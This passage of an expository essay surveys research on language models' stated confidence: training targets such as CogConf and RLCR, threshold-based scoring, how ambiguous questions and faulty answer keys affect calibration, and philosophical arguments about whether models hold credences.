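A developer could instead train a model to state how often its own sampled answers are correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, after publicly registering his methods and a rule for when to give up. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all ten were. Despite "Self-Consistency" in the title, the target depended on how many answers were correct, which can differ from how many agreed.

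The original plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. On those questions the two counts are the same, so the model was in effect learning to report agreement. The plan failed because nearly all the targets were high, and the model learned to write a high number every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, results for which the registered rule was to stop.

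Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back. Most of them had no correct samples, so their target was 5%. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 when he shuffled the targets among the questions. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its confidence could separate good answers from bad ones but was still poorly calibrated. Its accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. This second attempt wasn't part of the registered plan and used one small model, so it needs replication.

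The rescue is weak evidence that a model can learn to report agreement. Some of the restored questions presumably had samples that agreed on a wrong answer. An agreement target would have been high for those questions, but Cacioli's target was low.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, think that counting correct samples leaves something out. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and one that gives ten different wrong answers both have no correct samples, but Li and colleagues regard the first as firmly believing something false and the second as confused. Their target, CogConf, is meant to reflect the difference. Let $s$ be the share of samples that are correct and $H$ the entropy of the rest, grouped by meaning. With ten samples and no refusals to answer,

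$$\text{CogConf} = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1 - H/\log 10) & \text{if } s = 0,\\ s + 0.25\,(1-s)\,H/\log 10 & \text{if } s > 0. \end{cases}$$

When every sample is wrong, the target is higher if the samples give the same wrong answer. When some samples are right, the target is higher if the wrong ones give different answers, because no single wrong answer then competes strongly with the correct one.

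Li and colleagues trained two models to state this number, with a bonus for correct answers. Over six sets of questions, average ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4%, and average AUROC rose from 56.5% to 67.3%. On the two sets used in training, their Llama model had an ECE of 7.5%, compared with 10.2% when the target was the share of correct samples. ECE and AUROC compare confidence with correctness, so good values show that the target is useful for predicting correct answers, but they would be the same whether or not the target measured a belief. Li and colleagues nevertheless take such results to show that CogConf captures the model's internal belief.

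### Nine samples out of ten

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and also answers "Sydney" in nine of ten samples. The table shows the confidence each target calls for, depending on the tenth sample. Two rows use invented figures for the model's accuracy, 85% on questions about capitals and 70% on questions where nine of ten samples agree.

| Target | Tenth sample is "Canberra" | Tenth sample is "Melbourne" |
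|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that agree with the answer | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on this type of question, as for GPT-3 | 85% | 85% |
| Least squared error, if the model can use only the level of agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Least squared error, if the model can tell that the answer is wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Number of correct samples, on Cacioli's scale | 15% | 5% |
| CogConf | 10% | 21% |

As in the earlier Sydney example, the 90% is accurate only as a report of the samples.

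CogConf more than doubles when the only correct sample is replaced by another wrong one. That is hard to accept if CogConf is meant to be the chance of being right, though it makes some sense as a measure of how firmly the model holds a false belief. Like P(IK), CogConf is assigned to each question rather than each answer, so if the model happened to answer "Canberra", the target would still be 10%, even though a stated confidence of 100% would minimize the squared error.

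### A threshold in the instructions

Training can also make use of confidence without asking the model to state it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding an instruction to each question: "Answer only if you are > t confident". A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is worthwhile when

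$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 by answering. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and the same model should decline because it would expect to lose a full point.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers and declines correctly at every confidence threshold. Testers can check this from the model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds. The threshold is a percentage given in the instruction. The penalty for wrong answers gives that percentage an exact meaning, and the model never has to write a percentage itself.

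This is closely related to RLCR. A model that states a confidence $c$ could be committing itself to answer at every threshold below $c$ and decline at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up Kalai's points over all thresholds, with any positive weights for which the total is finite, gives a reward that favours both honest confidence and the best answer. If the weight at threshold $t$ is $2(1-t)$, the totals are

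$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

for a right and a wrong answer, which are exactly the RLCR rewards. So one could read "80%" from an RLCR model as a summary of when it would be worth answering. But the training never presents those choices, and a model that writes 80% might still answer when told to do so only above 90%.

Training with a single threshold improves calibration much less. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a mistake, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%. When they then made it answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded only for correctness.

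### Does training fix the referent?

A defender of trained confidence can argue that RLCR makes a model's percentages refer to its chance of being right, because it adjusts them until they match that chance. Engineers make a pressure gauge in the same way, by adjusting it until its readings match known pressures.

Training rewards the use of any cue that goes with correctness on the training questions. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, for example, a model could do quite well just by lowering its confidence whenever a paragraph seems to be missing. The RLCR model probably did rely on this cue to some extent, because its AUROC was 0.80 on new questions of this kind and 0.69 on ordinary HotpotQA, where nothing relevant is missing. But it must also have learned something more general, because the cue can't account for the 0.69, or for the 0.73 on trivia questions that came with no paragraphs.

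The failures are ambiguous. The ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA could mean that the model is bad at estimating its chance of being right about obscure facts, or that its stated confidence is a good measure of something else, such as how much a question resembles those the model got right in training.

The choice of reward also affects the confidence a model learns to state. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards that all have their maximum at $q = p$ but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less. Real training stops short of the maximum, so two models can learn to state different confidence levels even if both their rewards have their maximum at $q = p$.

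In one version of the GPT-3 experiment, the model expressed confidence on a five-step scale, and names such as "john" and "tom" worked slightly better as labels than "lowest" to "highest". Training linked "tom", which previously had nothing to do with confidence, to a certain range of accuracy, so training can evidently give an unrelated word this use. But the names were assigned according to accuracy on types of problem, and nothing in the training made "tom" refer to a single answer rather than the whole type.

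A percentage has an advantage over "tom" because people already use percentages to say how likely something is. The RLCR prompt also specifies that the number is the model's confidence in its solution, and the squared error encourages the model to use whatever it can detect about that particular solution. Together, the wording and the squared error make a fairly good case for reading an RLCR model's "80%" as an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The case is weaker for a model trained on CogConf, where the prompt is about the answer but the reward depends on how ten samples turned out.

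## Questions with more than one reading

Even if a model's "80%" is an estimate of the chance that its answer is right, the answer can fail in two ways. The model may have the fact wrong, or it may have misunderstood the question. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the chance of being right is a sum over the possible readings $r$:

$$\Pr(a \text{ is right} \mid q) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,\Pr(a \text{ is right} \mid r)$$

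For "Uruguay" in the World Cup example, only the men's football reading contributes to the sum, which gives the earlier 80%. If the model is only 90% sure that Uruguay is the right answer for men's football, the sum is 72% before the asker specifies men's football and 90% afterwards. The remaining 10% is the model's doubt about the answer, which clarifying the question doesn't remove.

A stated 80% could therefore mean that the model is sure of the fact but unsure how to read the question, the reverse, or about 89% sure of each. Its confidence summed over all the readings can also be high when the question is unclear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for the tallest building in the world. They might mean the height of the tip or of the highest occupied floor, but if one building is tallest by both measures, the model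 can be confident in its answer without knowing which they meant.

### Experiments with unclear questions

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the questions in NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches, were ambiguous. It used 14,042 of these questions for a task that involves finding every plausible answer and rewriting the question to fit each one. For example, one question asks where "the new fallout game" takes place, and one rewrite names the game as Fallout 76.

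Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, used this collection to test PaLM, a Google model. Their prompts showed PaLM how to write down an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering it. They measured confidence in two ways, by the token probability of the output and by the share of ten samples that matched the greedy answer. On clear questions the two did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.843 for token probability and 0.830 for the sample share. On AmbigQA, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.731, while that of the sample share stayed at 0.821. The ECE rose from 0.141 to 0.316 for token probability and from 0.103 to 0.120 for the sample share. Part of the difference may come from length, since writing out an interpretation adds tokens and so lowers the probability of the whole output.

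Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was right on any reading, however unlikely that reading was. "West Indies" would count as correct for the World Cup question, and a model that gave it 10% would look badly underconfident. The experiment therefore shows which measure better predicts factual mistakes on unclear questions, but not whether either measure includes doubt about what the asker meant.

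*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a less favourable result for six uncertainty measures, none of them stated confidence. High uncertainty went with many errors on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was high or low. The same kind of marking helps to explain this. For example, one question asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and the key accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia", so a model that alternates between them looks uncertain but is never marked wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that current uncertainty measures do little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

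Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, tried to separate the two sources of doubt. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US". GPT-3.5 then answers each clarified version ten times. If $Y$ is the answer, $C$ the clarification and $H$ the entropy, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

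$$H(Y \mid q) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid q)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid q, C)\big]}_{\text{spread left after clarifying}}$$

Suppose the clarifications of the World Cup question appear as often as askers mean them, and the model assigns probability 1 to the correct winner under each. The total is then about 0.71, all of it disagreement. The total would be the same if the question were clear and the model assigned the same probabilities as before to the four countries, but all of it would be spread left after clarifying.

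Hou and colleagues used the disagreement to identify the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 0.717. The AUROC was 0.549 for ordinary semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous. When people wrote the clarifications, the AUROC for the disagreement rose to 0.898, so most of the difficulty seems to be in thinking of the possible readings.

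Measuring disagreement between answers can miss ambiguity, however. If a model has information only about men's football and gives "Uruguay" for every sport, its answers agree and the question looks clear. Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers, group the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Their average AUROC over three sets of questions was 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that used answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, the two approaches were about equal, at 0.715 and 0.720. Asking the model directly gave 0.667, so even a fairly recent model is only moderately good at reporting that a question is ambiguous.

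Cole and colleagues suggest that all questions are somewhat ambiguous, and that the ambiguity depends on who is interpreting them. Even a question that seems clear, such as "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?", is ambiguous because the answer depends on the date.

### Does the model's own confidence fall?

If stated confidence accounts for doubt about what the question means, it should fall when the question becomes less clear. The evidence suggests that it falls only a little, if at all.

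*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked in full and with its main referent removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. But 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think", compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned what the model had assumed or that something was missing. The models were not asked how confident they were, and if asked for a percentage, they might still have given a lower one for the incomplete questions.

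*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to rate their confidence with a literal speaker and with a pragmatic one, who leaves more for the listener to infer. Ratings were higher with the pragmatic speaker, but only when the instruction was underspecified. This would be expected if the ratings included doubt about the speaker's meaning. The effect was small, though. For Claude it was 0.11 points, on top of an average of about 3.2 with the literal speaker.

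*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) studies how ambiguity is represented in models' activations. It uses 907 pairs of sentences, each an ambiguous sentence and a clear rewrite, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". Subtracting the average activations for the clear sentences from those for the ambiguous ones gives a direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction while the model runs makes it more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous, and the effect is larger for sentences that are ambiguous.

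In one example, the model had to say when the current Dalai Lama was born and rate its confidence from 0 to 5. It normally answered 1935 with a confidence of 5. With the direction added, it kept the same answer but described the question as slightly ambiguous and lowered its confidence to 4. It also invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, so its added doubt rested partly on a made-up fact and not only on the wording of the question.

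Nikas and colleagues also used the ambiguity directions in a training method, DART, which penalises changes to a model's activations outside those directions while the model learns to answer questions. On AmbigQA, DART lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B's token probabilities from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary training without the penalty lowered it to 0.127, and a version with random directions lowered it to 0.136, so most of the improvement came from the training itself, and the ambiguity directions seem to add a fairly small amount.

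Adding the directions to the same Llama model improved its stated confidence less, with almost no change in quality on two multiple-choice tests. The model may represent ambiguity internally but make little use of that representation when it writes a percentage. But Nikas and colleagues point out that the representation they found may not be specific to ambiguity, and they didn't compare it with representations of difficulty or general uncertainty.

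### Lack of knowledge or uncertainty in the data?

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more training could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the data themselves, like uncertainty about the next dice roll, and no amount of training would remove it. Hou and colleagues classify ambiguity as aleatoric because more training on politics wouldn't let a model identify the president of "this country" when the question doesn't specify which country.

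Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division doesn't suit a chatbot, which can ask the user a question. Doubt about which World Cup the user means is irreducible given only the words typed so far, but a single follow-up question can remove it. They cite an argument from engineering that uncertainty counts as epistemic until the agent stops asking, and aleatoric from then on. In any case, the user knows which World Cup they mean, so the model's doubt reflects missing knowledge rather than chance, though learning more sporting history would not supply that knowledge.

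The labels also depend on what researchers vary. Hou and colleagues borrowed their formula from work that compares separately trained models. In that work, disagreement between the models stands for lack of knowledge, and the average spread within each model stands for uncertainty in the data. Hou and colleagues varied the question instead of the model, so they had to swap the labels.

The definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible under one definition, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, but close to zero under another, which depends on how many hypotheses are left.

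Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful if researchers define them, for example in choosing what data to train on. Nahum and colleagues keep the division. They compared their own estimate of ambiguity with the usual one in 32 settings, and in 62% of them theirs was significantly less correlated with the estimate of missing knowledge. This is good evidence that researchers can measure the two kinds of doubt separately. It doesn't show that ambiguity is irreducible, and Nahum and colleagues themselves recommend asking for clarification. Cole and colleagues call doubt about a question's meaning "denotational", which describes what the doubt is about and leaves open whether anything can reduce it.

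### The answer key as another source of doubt

On a test, "correct" means that the marker accepted the answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $m$ the chance that the marker rejects a right answer, and $w$ the chance that the marker accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{marked correct}) = p(1-m) + (1-p)w.$$

If $p$ is 95%, $m$ is 5% and $w$ is 1%, the result is about 90%. A model that always stated its true chance of being right would be overconfident on this test by five points.

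An answer key also fixes one reading of each question. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find underspecified questions in four popular tests. The model flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions, but these figures are rough because it agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time. For the question in the paper's title, the key's answer is Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Another question is who wrote "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", but Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner wrote the second. The key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini's answer of Wagner was marked wrong.

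Huang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the flagged questions to fit the answer key. On questions from Google searches, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the key rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. This is an upper bound on the improvement from clearer questions, because the rewriter had access to the answers.

Changing how answers are marked can reverse which measure of confidence looks better. Cole and colleagues marked PaLM's answers under a loose rule, which accepted an answer that was right on any reading of the question, and a strict rule, which required it to be right on the reading closest to the one PaLM had written. The time and place questions come from SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked.

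| Questions | Rule | Marked correct | ECE of token probability | ECE of sample share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Loose | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.120 |
| AmbigQA | Strict | 41.9% | 0.287 | 0.147 |
| Time | Loose | 35.7% | 0.223 | 0.119 |
| Time | Strict | 29.1% | 0.157 | 0.167 |
| Place | Loose | 35.6% | 0.221 | 0.120 |
| Place | Strict | 29.0% | 0.156 | 0.176 |

PaLM's answers and both confidence scores were the same under loose and strict marking. On the time and place questions, the sample share had the lower ECE with loose marking, and token probability had the lower ECE with strict marking. Token probability was generally too low, and the sample share was mostly too high. Strict marking counted fewer answers as correct, so it brought accuracy closer to token probability and further from the sample share.

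Careful marking doesn't always prevent such problems. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both marked for correctness. But both had marked many requests for clarification, such as "Which chief?", as wrong answers, although the rules said to count them separately. A later audit changed 247 of the 1,420 labels.

### One number or two

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the total chance that it is the one they want, which is a good reason for the stated confidence to include every source of doubt. This matters most when a program uses the number. If a program forwards only answers with at least 90% confidence, the model should give "Uruguay" 80%, however certain it is about football, so that the program withholds the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues also prefer numbers to explanations when one automated system reports to another.

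A person who typed the question, however, already knows which sport they meant. The 80% in "Uruguay, 80%" reflects uncertainty about the sport, which a football fan could resolve at once, but the fan may read it as doubt about the winner and check a fact the model has right. It would be more useful to reply with nearly 100% confidence that Uruguay won the first men's football World Cup, and to ask whether the person meant football. A cricket fan would then notice the misunderstanding immediately.

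If almost every question is slightly ambiguous, a model that listed every reading would be tiresome. But people don't always notice when an answer rests on a different reading from theirs. A reasonable policy is for the model to state its reading and give its confidence for that reading when the asker can easily check it, and to give its total confidence across readings when nobody will check.

Doubt about the answer key is easier to deal with. It should count in a forecast of a test score, but someone asking about the World Cup has no reason to care whether a key would reject the right answer. A model trained against a faulty key may include that doubt anyway. One trained model, for example, gave "French" only 40% when the key required "Lithuanian-born French". The usual request for a probability doesn't specify what counts as correct, so two honest models could assign different probabilities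 to the same answer.

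## Who directed Fight Club? Whether a model's output can express a credence

A model's "80%" can be honest only if it reports something, presumably a degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether models have degrees of belief and whether researchers could detect them. Their example is the true proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

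Researchers have three main ways to measure a model's confidence that David Fincher directed Fight Club. They can ask the model how confident it is and treat a reply of "75%" as a credence of 0.75. They can ask it who directed the film 100 times and, if 95 of the answers are "David Fincher", infer a credence of about 0.95. Or they can ask it whether the statement is true or false and use the probability it assigns to "True", as in the P(True) method.

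Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if models do have them, researchers' measurements may not track them.

### Literal talk, unproven credences

The first claim would be wrong if "confidence" were shorthand for something less mental. Token probability doesn't fit, because researchers routinely attribute confidence in claims like "Fincher directed *Fight Club*," which isn't about which token comes next. "Confidence" could also mean any number that researchers can get out of a model and adjust until it is calibrated. Keeling and Street reply that researchers often say they want honest models. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning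 makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that it fails to report when it imitates someone else.

This seems right about research on honesty but less convincing for engineering work, since even if models had no beliefs, a method like RLCR would be just as useful for deciding which answers to check. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

For the second claim, they take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour, rather than a summary of someone's preferences as in Savage's theory. They argue that researchers must mean the mental state, because the researchers cite stated percentages and repeated answers as evidence, not consistent choices. The state must also be the same kind that people have, even if it is realised in computer hardware instead of neurons.

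A model's own reports are weak evidence that it has credences, because a system trained to imitate human text would probably produce those reports with or without them. This removes one reason to believe the model has credences but doesn't show that it lacks them. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) criticised debunking arguments against AI minds in *Deflating Deflationism*.

Keeling and Street see more promise in asking what best explains a model's abilities. Some models can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are might explain this, but so might patterns in language. Researchers have also trained probes, small separate networks that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activations contain information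 about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be correlated with the truth. That possibility is far-fetched, but it shows that information about truth doesn't have to be a belief. Even if the model does have beliefs, they might not come in degrees.

### One report out of many

Suppose a model does have a credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed Fight Club. It samples the tokens of its report, so "95%" is one of several reports it might give, each with its own probability. Whether it reports its credence correctly therefore depends partly on chance. Keeling and Street conclude that a single stated confidence can't directly indicate a credence.

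But people's reports vary too, as Keeling and Street accept. A forecaster who says 70% might have said 65% an hour later. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers rarely have a precise probability in mind. They round to multiples of five, partly because "52%" would suggest more precision than they have. They hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they're wrong. We don't usually conclude from this that their percentages express no credence.

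Random variation is a serious problem only when it is large. In one of Keeling and Street's examples, nearly all of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, so any one of them is close to the typical report. Researchers can remove the randomness by using the greedy answer, but this gives no better reason to think that the percentage matches a credence.

Bias is a bigger worry than noise because averaging doesn't remove it. If a model has a credence of 0.6 but nearly always writes "95%", the average of 100 reports will still be about 95%. The small chat models that nearly always state near-maximum confidence may have this problem.

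The point about chance shows little more than that the reports are noisy. But Keeling and Street also ask for a mechanism that connects the report to the credence, and that demand still has to be met. We have some idea of the connection in the forecaster's case, because the state that leads her to say "70%" also leads her to cancel a picnic. For a model, someone has to show that the state behind its "95%" similarly affects what it does elsewhere.

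### Temperature and sampling

Counting many answers reduces the noise, but the counts depend on settings that the user can often choose. A model gives each possible next token a score, $x_k$, and turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The user can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$.

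In another of Keeling and Street's examples, a model names Fincher in 40 of 100 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25. If these proportions are its probabilities at temperature 1, and each name is a single token, other sampling settings give the following results.

| Setting | Fincher | Coppola | Tarantino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
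| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, so if its credence is a fact about the model itself, it can't be 37%, 62% and 100% at once.

To fix this, Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and top-p sampling with $p = 1$, which excludes no tokens. The frequencies then reflect the probabilities the model learned. This is a reasonable way to deal with an outside influence. Boiling points depend on air pressure, for example, so chemists compare those of different liquids at a standard pressure.

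The repair doesn't explain why the undistorted frequencies should match a credence, and Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make them match. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory could provide part of such a mechanism for base models, because it explains why sample frequencies at temperature 1 would match accuracy. But matching accuracy isn't the same as expressing a belief. The theory also doesn't cover chat models trained with rewards, whose samples can agree with each other too often even at temperature 1 with nothing excluded.

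### From "Yes" to a credence

The third method uses token probabilities directly instead of sampling. But these are probabilities of tokens, while a credence is about a proposition. Keeling and Street consider three principles that might connect the two. Suppose a model gives the following invented probabilities to its possible replies to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

| Reply | Probability |
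|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.56 |
| Other ways to agree, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.14 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.03 |

The simple principle equates the credence in a proposition $X$ with the probability of "Yes" after a prompt $s_X$ that asks the model to affirm or deny $X$:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

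This gives 0.56. The counterexample is "Absolutely", which also affirms that Fincher directed the film but counts for nothing.

The additive principle therefore adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative replies, $A$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The result is now 0.70. But the model also gives some probability to words like "triangle" and "Basingstoke", which mean neither yes nor no. The probabilities of "Yes", "No" and their equivalents therefore add up to less than 1 (here 0.80), whereas the probabilities that Fincher did and didn't direct the film must add up to 1.

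The normalised principle leaves out everything except affirmations and denials, $D$:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in D} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. "Probably" is the counterexample this time. The principle counts "Yes" and "No" because they express attitudes to the proposition, but it excludes "Probably" and "Unsure", which also express attitudes, along with "triangle".

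Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include replies such as "Probably". A reply of "Yes" with probability 0.70 and a reply of "Probably" with probability 0.12 involve two scales, the probability of the word and the degree of belief it expresses. One could take a weighted average, counting "Yes" as 1, "Unsure" as 0.5, "No" as 0 and "Probably" as, say, 0.7. In the example this gives 0.83, or 0.86 if "Probably" counts as 0.9, so the choice matters little. But if a model nearly always replied "Probably", the value the researcher chose for that word would almost entirely determine the model's supposed credence. Everyday usage wouldn't settle which value to choose, because such words are very imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

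Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend essentially the normalised formula as a definition of a model's credence. They deliberately exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it", which they suggest combine an assent with a comment on the speaker's own state. Researchers can't properly check whether the comment fits the credence if the comment helped to determine it. On this view, a stated "80%" is an appropriate comment if the model's credence, calculated from its "Yes" and "No" replies, is 0.8.

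This is a good reason to leave out "I am quite sure", since it contains an assent that can be counted separately. It is a weaker reason to leave out "Probably", which may be the most natural reply for a model with a middling credence. If a model gives "Probably" 98% of the probability and splits the rest equally between "Yes" and "No", the formula ignores that 98% and puts the model's credence at 0.5.

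Hofweber and colleagues also think that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state that helps the model predict false text is working as it should. Further training that rewards truthfulness might turn such states into beliefs. If this is right, base models may have no credences, even though their sample frequencies match their accuracy best. The chat models that might have credences tend to have worse-calibrated frequencies.

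The last difficulty affects all three principles. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" is equivalent to the original question but can produce different probabilities. Kim and Kang changed the text before identical answers and found that such differences can be large. Any principle that relies on a single prompt needs a reason to prefer that prompt.

### Must a credence be a single stored number?

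Keeling and Street take a credence-like representation to pair a proposition with a single number. The accounts of human credence discussed earlier don't require the forecaster's brain to store a number such as 0.7. Her credence might instead be a pattern in her choices or a vague range. It seems unfair to hold a model to a stricter or looser standard.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from dispositions that can become active. In a neural network, the activations would encode the active attitudes, and the weights the dispositions. A model could therefore form a credence about Fincher when someone asks, without having stored one. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) likewise treat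 beliefs as internal representations that emerge in response to an input. On this view, two differently worded prompts might produce two different credences, each real but short-lived, with no further fact about which was the model's true credence. The effect of wording would then look less like a measurement problem.

Chalmers also proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't presuppose a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the present temperature and aims at another. In this sense, a model could assign a probability to Fincher being the director whether or not it has mental states. This claim is easier to defend, but if Keeling and Street are right, researchers mean that models have the same kind of state that people have.

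Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like. They look for internal representations because a model's behaviour is limited and its internal workings are fully open to inspection, though they accept that many accounts of belief don't require such representations. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria using probes on models' activations.

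| Criterion | Requirement | Result in Mendozza and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | It respects logic or the probability rules, and survives rewording | Moderate |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Found when the probes' training data were diverse |
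| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it reliably changed behaviour |

No single criterion is enough. One earlier type of probe was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that its accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe was evidently detecting a feature that correlated with truth only in simple positive sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also pass the coherence tests.

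Use is the hardest criterion to test, because nobody fully understands how a model turns its beliefs, if it has any, into text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain after researchers have pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation to give advice.

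Uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. A model that tracked the truth about films in one way and about cities in another would in some sense have beliefs, but it would have no single representation of truth for a probe to find.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism. Their results on use are particularly helpful because they show more than the presence of information about truth. But the moderate result for coherence matters a lot for credences, because a degree of belief needs to stand in roughly the right numerical relations to others, whereas a state that distinguishes true from false could count as a belief even if it is a little inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026) add behavioural evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they find that a single inferred degree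 of belief helps to predict what highly capable models will do. Even so, a model could have an internal credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and write "95%" for some unrelated reason.

### Confidence as testimony

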